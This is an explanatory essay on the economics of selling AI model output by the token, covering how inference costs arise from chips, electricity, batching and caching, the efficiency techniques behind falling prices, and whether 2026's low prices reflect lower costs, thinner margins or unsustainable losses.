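# Low-price strategies in AI services, and how electricity and chip supply affect the price of inference

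## What it takes to sell AI by the token

AI companies sell the text that their language models produce by the token, a word or piece of a word that is the unit of both computation and billing. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, puts a token at about three quarters of an English word. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, which is more text than *War and Peace*. Producing this text is called inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Inference runs on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Data centres house thousands of them and use a great deal of electricity.

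During 2026, many token prices fell by half or more, while accelerator rents rose for most of the year. A seller that cuts its prices while its main input gets more expensive has become much more efficient, started with a large margin, or is selling below cost. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how tokens are produced.

### One request through a data centre

When a user uploads a 20,000-token contract and asks a question about it, software turns the text into tokens and sends them to a group of accelerators that hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The chips process the whole prompt together, in one or a few passes through the model. This phase, called prefill, ends with the first token of the answer. In the next phase, called decode, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again to produce the next one, until the answer ends. A 1,000-token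 answer therefore takes about 1,000 passes.

The chips keep intermediate results for each token they have already processed so that they do not have to reprocess the contract on every pass. This store is called the KV cache, after the two sets of numbers it holds, "keys" and "values". When the user asks a follow-up question, the machine can reuse the cache and process only the new tokens, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes. Sellers call text that they have processed and stored in this way cached input.

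A price list has at least three prices for the same model, as in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory known for its low prices.

| Model and date of price list (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, 5 December | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
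| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |

Output costs more than input because generating it makes less use of a chip's arithmetic capacity. An accelerator does arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from its own memory. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that Google's TPU v5e chip has to use each weight it fetches on about 240 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. A prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to do that during prefill, when the chip processes input. During decode, when it generates output, each conversation supplies only one token per pass, so a single user leaves nearly all the arithmetic capacity idle while the chip waits on memory. When few requests share the chip, prefill can cost as little as 1/200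 of decode, according to *AlignedServe* (2026), a paper on serving systems.

Prices follow this only loosely. Anthropic charges exactly five times as much for output as for input on every model in its list, including the small Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. That looks more like a company pricing rule than a measurement of costs. DeepSeek charges three times as much for output as for input.

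Cached input is cheap because the machine skips prefill. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing these caches on disk, puts the saving at up to about 90% of the cost per token. But the caches take up space. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey, calculates that a 128,000-token prompt to a model with 70 billion parameters produces a cache of about 40 GiB, roughly half the memory of an H100. Anthropic therefore charges 1.25 times the input price for text it stores for five minutes and twice the input price for text it stores for an hour.

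On Claude Fable 5.2, a second question about the contract costs about 21 cents if nothing is in the cache, assuming a 200-token question and another 1,000-token answer. With the contract already cached, it costs under 6 cents, mostly for the answer. Long sessions depend heavily on this discount because the model rereads its own history dozens of times. Fable's 97.5% discount is deeper than the saving in *Tutti*. Anthropic may run its caches more efficiently than the systems in published research, or it may accept a thinner margin on long sessions; the price list doesn't show which.

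### Batching and utilisation

Batching reduces idle arithmetic in decode by serving many requests at once on the same chips, so that they share each fetch of the weights. For a model of 13 billion parameters on eight TPUs, How To Scale Your Model calculates a ceiling of 201 tokens a second with one conversation and 659 with eight. The cost per token drops by more than two thirds, but each user's stream slows from 201 tokens a second to 82. With sixteen conversations, the total is 788 and each user gets 49. The gains shrink because the chips must read a separate KV cache for each conversation, and around sixteen conversations fill the memory.

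Those are theoretical limits, and real systems reach 20 to 50% of the peak, according to *Inference Arithmetic*, a talk on serving costs. Measurements show the same trend, though. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 2,993 medical requests through a model on two Nvidia A800 cards. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the total time from 2,034 seconds to 774. Beyond 48, throughput dropped sharply.

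Bigger batches are cheaper to run but slower, so sellers can charge more for speed. Anthropic's October price for a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 was $10 for customers who could wait, $20 at standard speed and $40 in fast mode. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate, or $120, for the "Ultrafast" setting of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model is the same at every speed. Customers who pay more are largely buying a place in a smaller batch, and so a bigger share of the machine.

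A seller can only fill a batch if enough requests arrive. Utilisation is the share of a chip's time or capacity that goes to paid work, and it varies with the clock, while the rent on the chip does not. DeepSeek's prices are a plain example. It charges double from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which in Beijing is the office day with a break for lunch. (The scheme arrived in August as part of a steep price rise, which Fortune's *deepseek increases prices for ai services by multiple times* (2026) covered.)

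### The hourly cost of a machine, divided by its tokens

All of this comes down to one identity, on which the rest of the argument relies:

serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it serves in an hour

A machine that costs $3 an hour and serves 3 million tokens an hour serves them at $1 per million. If requests fill only a third of its capacity, the cost rises to $3 per million. Better chips, better software and fuller batches increase the number of tokens served per hour, while chip rents and electricity prices affect the hourly cost. Token prices can therefore fall while chip rents rise without anybody losing money, as long as output per machine grows faster than the rent.

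Utilisation greatly affects the cost of a token. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, rented two H100s from Microsoft's Azure cloud for $13.96 an hour and ran Mixtral 8x7B, a freely downloadable model, at different rates of traffic. The cost of a million output tokens fell from $15.25 at one request a second to $0.87 at 25 requests a second. The higher figure follows from the rental price, since one 256-token answer each second comes to about 0.92 million tokens an hour, and $13.96 divided by 0.92 is a little over $15.

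Cost figures from different sources can be impossible to compare because they count different tokens or include different expenses in the hourly cost. Patil divides cost by output tokens alone, though each request also carried two input tokens for every output token, so counting both would cut his figures by two thirds. Zhuang and colleagues put a company-owned A800 card at about $0.79 an hour, against $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable computing power from a cloud provider. Part of that gap is the provider's profit, but the lower figure also leaves out the host server, the rack, the network and the staff.

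"Cost" has three meanings in arguments about AI prices. Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more token on machines already in place, which on a half-empty machine is little more than the cost of electricity. Serving cost, the quantity in the identity, covers chips, buildings, electricity and upkeep, spread over the tokens served. Full cost adds training, research, salaries and the company's other spending. Training costs the same however many tokens the company sells, so full cost per token falls quickly as sales grow.

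A hypothetical seller has a marginal cost of $0.10 per million tokens, a serving cost of $1 and a full cost of $2.50. At a price of $0.50, selling is better than leaving its machines idle, but the seller will never earn enough to replace them. At $1.50, its inference is profitable, with a gross margin (revenue minus serving cost, as a share of revenue) of one third, but the company still loses $1 per million tokens once training and staff costs are included.

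### Who sells

Laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sell tokens from models they trained themselves, and they have to recover the cost of that training. Other companies sell tokens from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These hosts paid nothing for the training, so their full cost is close to their serving cost, and they compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. Marketplaces increase this competition. OpenRouter (2026), on its page *OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra Pro (batch)*, explains that different companies host the same model and that a customer can have each request sent to the cheapest. If an efficient host can serve an open-weight model for $1, it is hard for anyone else, including the laboratory that made it, to charge much more.

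Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell tokens from other companies' models (Claude is on all three) and also rent out chips by the hour, as Azure did to Patil. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave mainly rent out chips. For a seller that owns no machines, this rent is the numerator in the cost per token. Companies that rent out chips can do well from a boom in inference even if the companies selling tokens do not.

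### Low cost and low price

The standard vocabulary for competing on cost comes from the Harvard economist Michael Porter, who named cost leadership as one of a few basic strategies open to a firm. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Porter's Generic Competitive Strategies (ways of competing)* defines the cost leader as the low-cost producer in its industry. Such a firm earns above-average returns as long as it can charge close to the average price, so it doesn't have to be the cheapest seller. In his Harvard Business Review essay *What Is Strategy* (1996), Porter wrote that "cost advantage arises from performing particular activities more efficiently than competitors". For a seller of tokens, those activities would include buying chips well, packing batches tightly and keeping the machines busy at night.

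Charging low prices is different from having low costs, though people have long confused the two. *Competitive Marketing Strategy* (1991), an article revisiting Porter's scheme, rejected the idea that a firm competing on price must be following a low-cost strategy. Suppose one seller can serve a million tokens for $0.60 and a rival needs $1.20. At a market price of $1, the first is a cost leader and makes $0.40, while the second loses $0.20. If the second cuts its price to $0.50, it becomes the cheapest on the market but loses $0.70. A customer comparing price lists would think it was the more efficient seller. A price war would reveal the difference, because the low-cost firm can stay profitable while its competitors lose money, as *Porter's Generic Strategies*, a teaching note from the Athens University of Economics and Business, points out.

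Cost leadership may, however, take heavy investment and perhaps start-up losses to build market share, according to Martin's *Generic Competitive Strategies*, a professor's summary of Porter's 1980 book. In inference, a low price attracts more requests, which fill the batches and lower the serving cost, so a price that loses money on an empty machine may earn money on a full one. Current losses therefore don't prove that a seller's strategy is unsound, but the strategy does depend on enough requests arriving and on rivals not reaching the same costs first. Martin also lists ways a cost leader can lose its position, including new technology that wipes out the value of past investment, which is an obvious worry for a company that owns many of last year's chips.

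### Three views and five questions

There are three main explanations for cheap tokens. The first is that better chips, software and models produce so many more tokens per machine-hour that efficient sellers profit at prices that would have ruined them a year or two earlier. The second is that sellers are losing money on tokens, investors or richer parts of the business are covering the losses, and prices will rise when that money runs out. The third is that scarce chips and electricity set the price, so tokens get cheaper or more expensive as available capacity changes, whatever any one seller's strategy.

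The views can each be right about some sellers at some times. They part on five questions.

1. What does a million tokens cost to serve, and how much of that is electricity? If serving costs sit far below current prices, it becomes hard to argue that every token sells at a loss.
2. Does the supply of electricity limit how much inference companies can sell? Power could be a small part of the bill and still be the thing that stops a data centre from opening.
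3. Does the number of chips move token prices? The scarcity view needs it to, and the fall in token prices while chip rents rose is awkward for it.
4. Do the low-price sellers cover their costs, and which of the three costs do they cover?
5. Do cheaper tokens bring in more money? Halving the price raises revenue only if customers then use more than twice as many tokens, and the extra tokens need machines too.

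## The view that low prices come from low costs

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with input and output prices 20% lower than those of its previous model, Opus 5, and a cached input price 60% lower. Anthropic said the new model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5, and its pricing reflects that" (quoted in Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). People who think low prices come from low costs would apply the same explanation to most of the market.

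*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a benchmark of DeepSeek's R1 model on Nvidia's B300 chip, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Each chip served about 1,000 tokens a second without any of three software techniques, about 8,000 with two of them, and about 14,000 with all three. The hourly cost of the chip was the same throughout, so the cost per token fell by about 93%.

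Newer hardware also lowers costs. Nvidia's GB300 system serves about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100 when engineers have tuned both, and it costs about 70% more to own and run, so each token costs about a tenth as much. The 40% rise in one-year H100 rental prices between October 2025 and May 2026 is small by comparison.

The fourteenfold gain, though, is measured against a chip running none of the three techniques, and DeepSeek was already using at least two of them in its live service in 2025. The figure therefore reflects the gap between careless and careful operators more than a year's progress.

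### Less work for each token

In a conventional ("dense") model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3%, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) by Hugging Face, which distributes the model's files. All the weights must still stay in memory, because the router could pick any expert. At half a byte each, they take up about 800 GB, the memory of ten H100s. Storing conversations takes additional memory.

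DeepSeek has since cut the share of parameters that are active further. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) finds that the untuned version of that newer model has similar knowledge, reasoning and coding ability to the untuned V4-Pro, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The report attributes some of this to better training data, so the architecture doesn't account for the whole saving. Most of the prompt passes through only the first 20 of the new model's 40 layers, and the later layers use values computed from the twentieth layer's output. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt (prefill) and 16 billion when writing (decode), which nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt.

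Lower-precision numbers reduce costs further. A weight stored in four bits takes half the memory of one stored in eight. Most of the time in decode is spent waiting for memory, so a chip that fetches half as many bytes per token can produce up to twice as many tokens. In the comparison by Nishball and colleagues, moving the GB300 from eight-bit to four-bit numbers raised its lead over the H100 from 17 times to 32 times. The H100 has no native four-bit arithmetic, so a seller needs the newer chip to get that part of the gain.

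Storing numbers in four bits risks rounding error, because four bits can represent only 16 values. For the KV cache of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek stores an extra eight-bit scale factor with every 16 numbers, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits instead of eight. It also rounds the numbers in the same way during the last stage of training, so that the model adapts to the coarser values. The report describes the loss of quality as marginal.

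Sparse attention reduces the cost of processing long texts. To produce a token, a model compares it with earlier tokens, a step called attention. Standard attention uses every earlier token, so each word of an answer about a large codebase costs much more to produce than a word in a short chat. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a "lightning indexer", a scoring step that takes little compute and rates all the earlier tokens for relevance, so that full attention runs only on the highest-rated ones.

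V4 shortens the list before rating it. In some layers it merges every four tokens into one entry and then rates the entries. In others it merges every 128 tokens into one, which makes the list so short that the rating step is unnecessary. Hugging Face reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the cache memory. In V4.1-Flash, the arithmetic for each new token depends even less on context length, rising by only a quarter when the context grows 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million. These savings apply mainly to long documents and long agent sessions, because a short chat has little to skip.

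As arithmetic got cheaper, storing and moving the cache became the tighter limit. A seller that reuses context has to store the cache and load it back quickly. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes of fast memory for each token of context, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text. A 128,000-token prompt therefore takes about 0.11 GB, compared with about 40 GB for the conventional 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section. Most of the reduction comes from merging tokens and sharing one cache across many layers.

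The copy that DeepSeek keeps on disk between a user's requests is about an eighth of the size it was for V4-Flash, the earlier small model. Part of that reduction comes from no longer saving the detailed record that each layer holds of the last stretch of text. When the user returns, the machine reprocesses the last stretch of the prompt and rebuilds an approximate version of the record.

Agents make caching worthwhile. When SemiAnalysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it used about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache. Nishball and colleagues estimate that on this mix they paid an average of $0.99 per million tokens for Opus 4.7, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.

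Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This takes little more time than producing one token because, much like prefill, it uses arithmetic capacity on the chip that would otherwise sit idle. Working from left to right, the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability equal to its own probability for that token divided by the small model's, capped at one. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies a replacement token. This rule reproduces the large model's output distribution exactly, so the customer loses no quality. If a round of drafting and checking takes 35 milliseconds and yields 2.5 tokens on average, each token takes 14 milliseconds, compared with perhaps 30 for the large model alone.

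*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drafter that DeepSeek built for V4. A drafter that guesses several words at the same time can mix up two good continuations, so that "of course" and "no problem" come out as "of problem". DSpark adds a light step that makes each guess depend on the one before. It also estimates how likely each guess is to pass the check and drops the doubtful ones when the machine is busy, because checking a wrong guess uses capacity that could serve another customer. On live traffic, at the same total throughput, V4-Flash users got their text 60 to 85% faster and V4-Pro users 57 to 78% faster than with DeepSeek's earlier system, which already drafted one token ahead.

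Extra speed lowers the cost only if the seller uses it to run bigger batches, adding users until each stream slows to its old pace. The B300 benchmark measures the saving more directly. Drafting, the last of the three techniques added, raised the chip's output by 75%, from about 8,000 tokens a second to about 14,000.

The other two techniques in that benchmark were running prefill and decode on separate machines and spreading a model's experts over many chips. Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory, so they interfere with each other on a shared machine, and a newly arrived 100,000-token contract can delay everyone else's answers. With separate groups of chips, one group reads prompts at full speed and sends the finished caches over the network to the other, which handles as many conversations at once as its memory allows. The benchmark used both techniques together, so the published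 figures don't show how much of the eightfold gain came from each.

### Big sellers and their own chips

Spreading the experts over many chips lowers the cost per token only for a seller with a lot of traffic. If each layer of a model has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, a batch of 320 conversations gives the average expert ten tokens per pass. Keeping a TPU v5e busy takes about 240 tokens per expert, or 7,680 conversations at once. A host with a few hundred users can download the same weights and rent the same chips as DeepSeek and still pay much more per token.

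Large sellers also have steadier traffic. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress will vary by chance by about 10% either way for a seller that averages 100, but by only about 1% for one that averages 10,000. The small seller therefore has to keep proportionally more spare capacity to avoid making customers wait. Size helps less with the daily cycle, because customers in one region sleep at about the same time.

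Buying in bulk lowers costs less than one might expect. Nishball and colleagues surveyed cloud companies and found that a specialist AI cloud might pay twice as much as Amazon or Google for the same Nvidia network switch. But paying 94% more for networking raises the capital cost of a full rack by only about 10%.

The larger possible saving is the chip supplier's profit. Nvidia aims for a gross margin in the mid-70s, according to the same article, so roughly three quarters of what a buyer pays for a system is Nvidia's gross profit. Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, so neither pays that margin on them. Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour, of which $2 repays the purchase price. At a 75% margin, $1.50 is Nvidia's gross profit and $0.50 is the cost of making the machine. A company that built an equally good machine for the same $0.50, and spent another $0.50 an hour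 on designing it, would pay $2 an hour in total, so its tokens would cost a third less to produce.

Those assumptions are generous. Design is a fixed cost, so only a company that will use the chips in very large numbers can spread it that thinly. The chip also has to be as good as Nvidia's. Nishball and colleagues judge that Nvidia still leads in software and reliability, but that Google's seventh TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3 improved on their predecessors about as much as Nvidia's chips did. Neither Google nor Amazon publishes what its chips cost to make. The saving also goes first to the chip's owner, so Amazon decides how much of what it saves by not paying Nvidia's margin to pass on to Anthropic, which runs Claude partly on Trainium.

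A second advantage of owning the chip is that a company can fit the model and the hardware to each other. DeepSeek's V4 models use a standard four-bit format for the arithmetic in their indexers. Other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's experiments, but the company wanted the models to run on as many kinds of hardware as possible. A company that designed both the model and the chip could choose a more accurate format and build circuits for it.

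### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Costs could therefore have fallen a long way. Researchers measure how far prices have fallen by tracking what a buyer has to pay each year for the same level of ability.

The simplest approach uses list prices. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) combines 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 with a snapshot of 318 models on OpenRouter. Its headline figure is a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or nearly a factor of four a year. The newer model is far better, so 600-fold understates the fall in price for a fixed level of ability.

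Du then sorts models into tiers by price and fits a curve to each. Prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier (under $0.50) and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while the top tier has hardly any trend. The paper's name refers to Moore's law, under which the price of computing halves about every two years. Sorting by price makes the result harder to interpret, since a model line that gets cheap enough should move to a lower tier and drop out of its original tier's trend.

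Du also finds a break in the trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point where competition replaced technology as the main influence on prices. This is consistent with that month's events, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests, because that p-value assumes the date was fixed in advance. Du instead tried every candidate date and kept the one with the largest test statistic, 5.74. A search over many dates requires a higher threshold, about 5.9 at the usual 5% level, and this break falls just short of it.

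A 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, followed the token price of models that reached fixed levels of ability, measured by scores on standard tests. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Progress* that this range is too high, because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, which can offset a lower price per token. They therefore calculated what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any seller was charging at the time. They took the prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main sample leaves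 out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost.

The yearly fall in that sample, as a factor, was as follows.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | too few models | too few models |

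These estimates are very uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval on the first figure runs from 2.4 to 11.5. For SWE-bench Verified, which has only 13 data points, it runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices may not have fallen at all. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. Although the price of any given level of ability fell, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and used more tokens.

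### Lower costs or thinner margins

A seller can lower its price because the token costs less to make or because it accepts less profit, and price data alone don't show which. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the two using open-weight models. Competition among hosts should hold the price of such a model close to its serving cost, so a fall in that price should mostly reflect a fall in cost. If prices across all models fall faster than those of open-weight models, the difference probably comes from shrinking margins.

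By that measure, margins explain little of the fall on the science test, where 5.3 is only about 15% more than 4.6. On the mathematics test, 11.7 is two and a half times 4.7, so margins explain more than a third of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. The open-weight trend also reflects cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues remove that effect by assuming that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year. The remaining fall, a factor of a little over three a year on both tests, is their estimate of the engineering gain from better models and software.

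This is the best separation anyone has managed with public prices, but it has two weaknesses. First, competition prevents large markups but not losses. The study uses the cheapest host for each model, and if that host sells below cost to win customers, its low price would appear in the data as technical progress. Second, the threefold gain comes only from open-weight models that improved on earlier ones. When all open-weight models are included, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2-fold, and it disappears after the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably argue that a cost-conscious buyer would choose from the narrower sample, but the threefold gain therefore describes the best models on offer and is a poor guide to the typical one.

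Du divides the credit much more boldly, attributing about 104% of the cost reduction to software and model design and a slightly negative share to chips. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated these shares. Its productivity analysis also uses prices where it needs costs, so if a company halved its price by giving up its profit, the analysis would record a large gain in efficiency. The same analysis finds almost no improvement between late 2024 and late 2025, while Gundlach and colleagues, whose data cover nearly all of that year, find prices falling five- to tenfold annually.

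Some of the engineering gain also has a cost that the price of a token leaves out. Companies can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, for example by distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much training compute yields a roughly tenfold saving in inference. The cost of serving the model then falls, but the full cost, including training, may fall much less or even rise for a company with few customers.

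Gross margins would show whether low prices come from low costs, but the laboratories seldom publish them. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% within the year. If so, the cost of serving a dollar's worth of tokens fell from 62 cents to under 30, and Anthropic was keeping the savings. The estimate comes from an outside firm that sells research on the industry, and it predates the price cuts of the summer and autumn.

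Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, but this is the cost to the customer. On SemiAnalysis's mix of cached and fresh tokens, the new prices alone would cut the bill by nearly 40%, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, adds that the model uses fewer tokens per task. Neither page gives a figure for the compute saved. A seller with a 70% margin could cut its prices by 38% with no engineering gain and still keep a margin of about 52%. Opus 5.5 may well need less compute, but the price cut isn't evidence of how much less.

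OpenAI's steepest price cut is harder to explain by engineering. In July 2026 it lowered the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, five weeks after announcing the model. If its margin at launch was 70%, OpenAI would lose 50 cents on every dollar of sales at the new price, unless its serving costs also fell. To break even, it would have had to cut those costs by a third in five weeks. A much higher launch margin would reduce or remove the need for such a cut.

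## The view that low prices are losses that cannot last

People who hold the second view see a price cut like Luna's as a company paying to keep its customers. They often call this a race to the bottom, as in Martindale's (2026) Tom's Hardware headline, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the corporate spending management company Ramp, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are destroying their own ability to profit. He told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that investors expect better models to command higher prices, but that technology markets don't normally work that way.

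Shortly after the Nasdaq index lost 10% in one week of November 2026, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in *On the Money* that the two laboratories need at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to break even. In July their combined revenue was running at about $77 billion a year, according to *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), a note from the investment data firm PitchBook. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) argues that they can't close this gap because cheap open-weight models from China already do most of what customers want. The laboratories sell cheap models too, but he doesn't think cheap tokens can bring in trillions.

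Rolfes estimates that the lowest prices on the market are below serving cost and that private lenders cover the difference. If so, the low prices will last until lenders want better terms.

Microsoft has already ended one such subsidy. It reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average user of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and up to $80 on some heavy users. The Chinese financial journalist 许 reports in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？* that the subsidy ended on 1 June 2026, when Microsoft began giving subscribers $19 of token credit for their $19 monthly fee. Some users estimated that a single session with a coding agent cost $30 to $40.

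### Undercutting down to marginal cost

The theory behind the race to the bottom dates from 1883, when the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked what happens if several firms sell an identical product and every customer buys from the cheapest. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a paper on AI agents that set prices, gives an example, with amounts here in dollars. Two firms can each make a unit for $0.10. Customers want 1,000 units and will pay up to $0.36 for each.

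If both firms charge $0.36, they split the market and earn $130 each. A firm that lowers its price by one step, to $0.347, takes every customer and earns $247, and the other firm earns nothing unless it goes lower still. The undercutting stops at $0.126, where each firm earns $13. Another cut would not raise a firm's profit, because it would sell twice as many units at half the margin. With three firms, the price has to fall one step further, to $0.113, because each firm has a smaller share of the market and gains more by taking all of it.

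Two sellers are therefore enough to eliminate nine tenths of the profit, and the rest has to cover fixed costs. The hypothetical seller has a marginal cost of $0.10, a serving cost of $1 and a full cost of $2.50. A Bertrand price war between sellers with half-empty machines would push its price towards $0.10. That price can't last, because sellers who can't afford to replace their machines eventually switch them off, and the price recovers to about $1.

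Nothing in the economic model raises the price from $1 to $2.50, though. A host that serves someone else's open-weight model can keep charging $1 indefinitely. The laboratory that trained the model never recovers the other $1.50, and it soon has to train a new one because the old one goes out of date. The argument that low prices cannot last therefore applies much more strongly to laboratories than to hosts, and even laboratories could spend less on training instead of raising prices.

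### Where AI fits the model and where it doesn't

Customers can switch easily. Woolf points out that they can try another model by flipping a toggle in a coding tool or changing a line in a request to OpenRouter. Bonggolto (2026), in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude*, made the same point in June. Spending data support this too. Kharazian told Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another when a new model comes out.

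Open-weight models give customers a cheap alternative. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. It also cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it, because a credible threat to leave is enough to get a discount. By August 2026, customers from Silicon Valley to Europe were switching to DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

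The products aren't identical, however. In June, Semafor put the per-token price of Anthropic's top model, Fable, at about 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4. Some customers responded by sending only their hard tasks to Fable, which saved them up to 95%. In a pure Bertrand market, nobody would have used the more expensive model.

Rolfes tries to show why a buyer might rationally pay more. In his example, an agent uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens each time it attempts a task. One attempt costs $0.60 on Claude Opus 4.8 and about $0.13 on Muse Spark, Meta's cheap model. He assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. Including the wasted time, a finished task then costs about $2.56 on Opus and $5.83 on Muse Spark.

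The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on assumed success rates. By Rolfes's own calculation, the two models cost the same if Muse Spark succeeds 87.6% of the time. If a premium model's success rate were only two or three points higher than a cheap one's, the premium would no longer be worth paying, so premium models can keep their high prices only while cheap models are clearly less reliable. Failures also cost very little in work such as drafting or internal search, where the cheap model is easily the better choice.

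*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found only a weak relation between a model's price and its usage. Expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic were heavily used, which is hard to reconcile with Baker's remark that almost nobody needs frontier models. But the study appeared in January, before the price war, and people who use a marketplace for comparing models may not be typical customers.

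Concerns about trust can favor either established sellers or open-weight models. Rolfes argues that a large company can't easily replace the permissions, audit trails and administrative tools around an agent every quarter, which protects the established seller. Baker replies in effect that a company worried about its data can download an open-weight model and keep everything in-house.

Bundling also weakens the model, because many customers never see a token price. Most consumers pay either nothing or a flat fee of around $20 a month. Google includes its Gemini models in Search and its office software, and Rolfes thinks Meta sells Muse Spark near or below cost because it earns its money from advertising. If he is right about Meta, its low prices could last for many years, since they don't depend on outside lenders. That would hurt the laboratories more than competition from a rival whose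 funding might run out.

Bertrand also assumed that the cheapest seller could serve everybody. A seller with a limited number of chips can't, so a rival can charge more and still find customers. This limit matters in 2026, when chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions, according to Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (30 November 2026).

### China, May 2024

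China had its price war first. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and advertised it as 99.3% cheaper than the industry, comparing it with the price of about 120 yuan that rivals charged for their largest models.

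Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the input price of Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Baidu made two of its smaller models free within hours, and Tencent and the speech technology company iFlytek followed with free models the next day. In a little over two weeks, the price of a small Chinese model had fallen to zero, which is below marginal cost. Prices for the top models fell much less. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, for example, went from 120 yuan to 40.

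Kai-Fu Lee, an investor whose start-up 01.AI sold its own models, refused to match the price cuts and called them a contest in which everybody loses. By early 2025 his company had stopped training very large models. Most of the others, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, carried on, so if ByteDance and Alibaba hoped to drive out their much smaller rivals, they failed.

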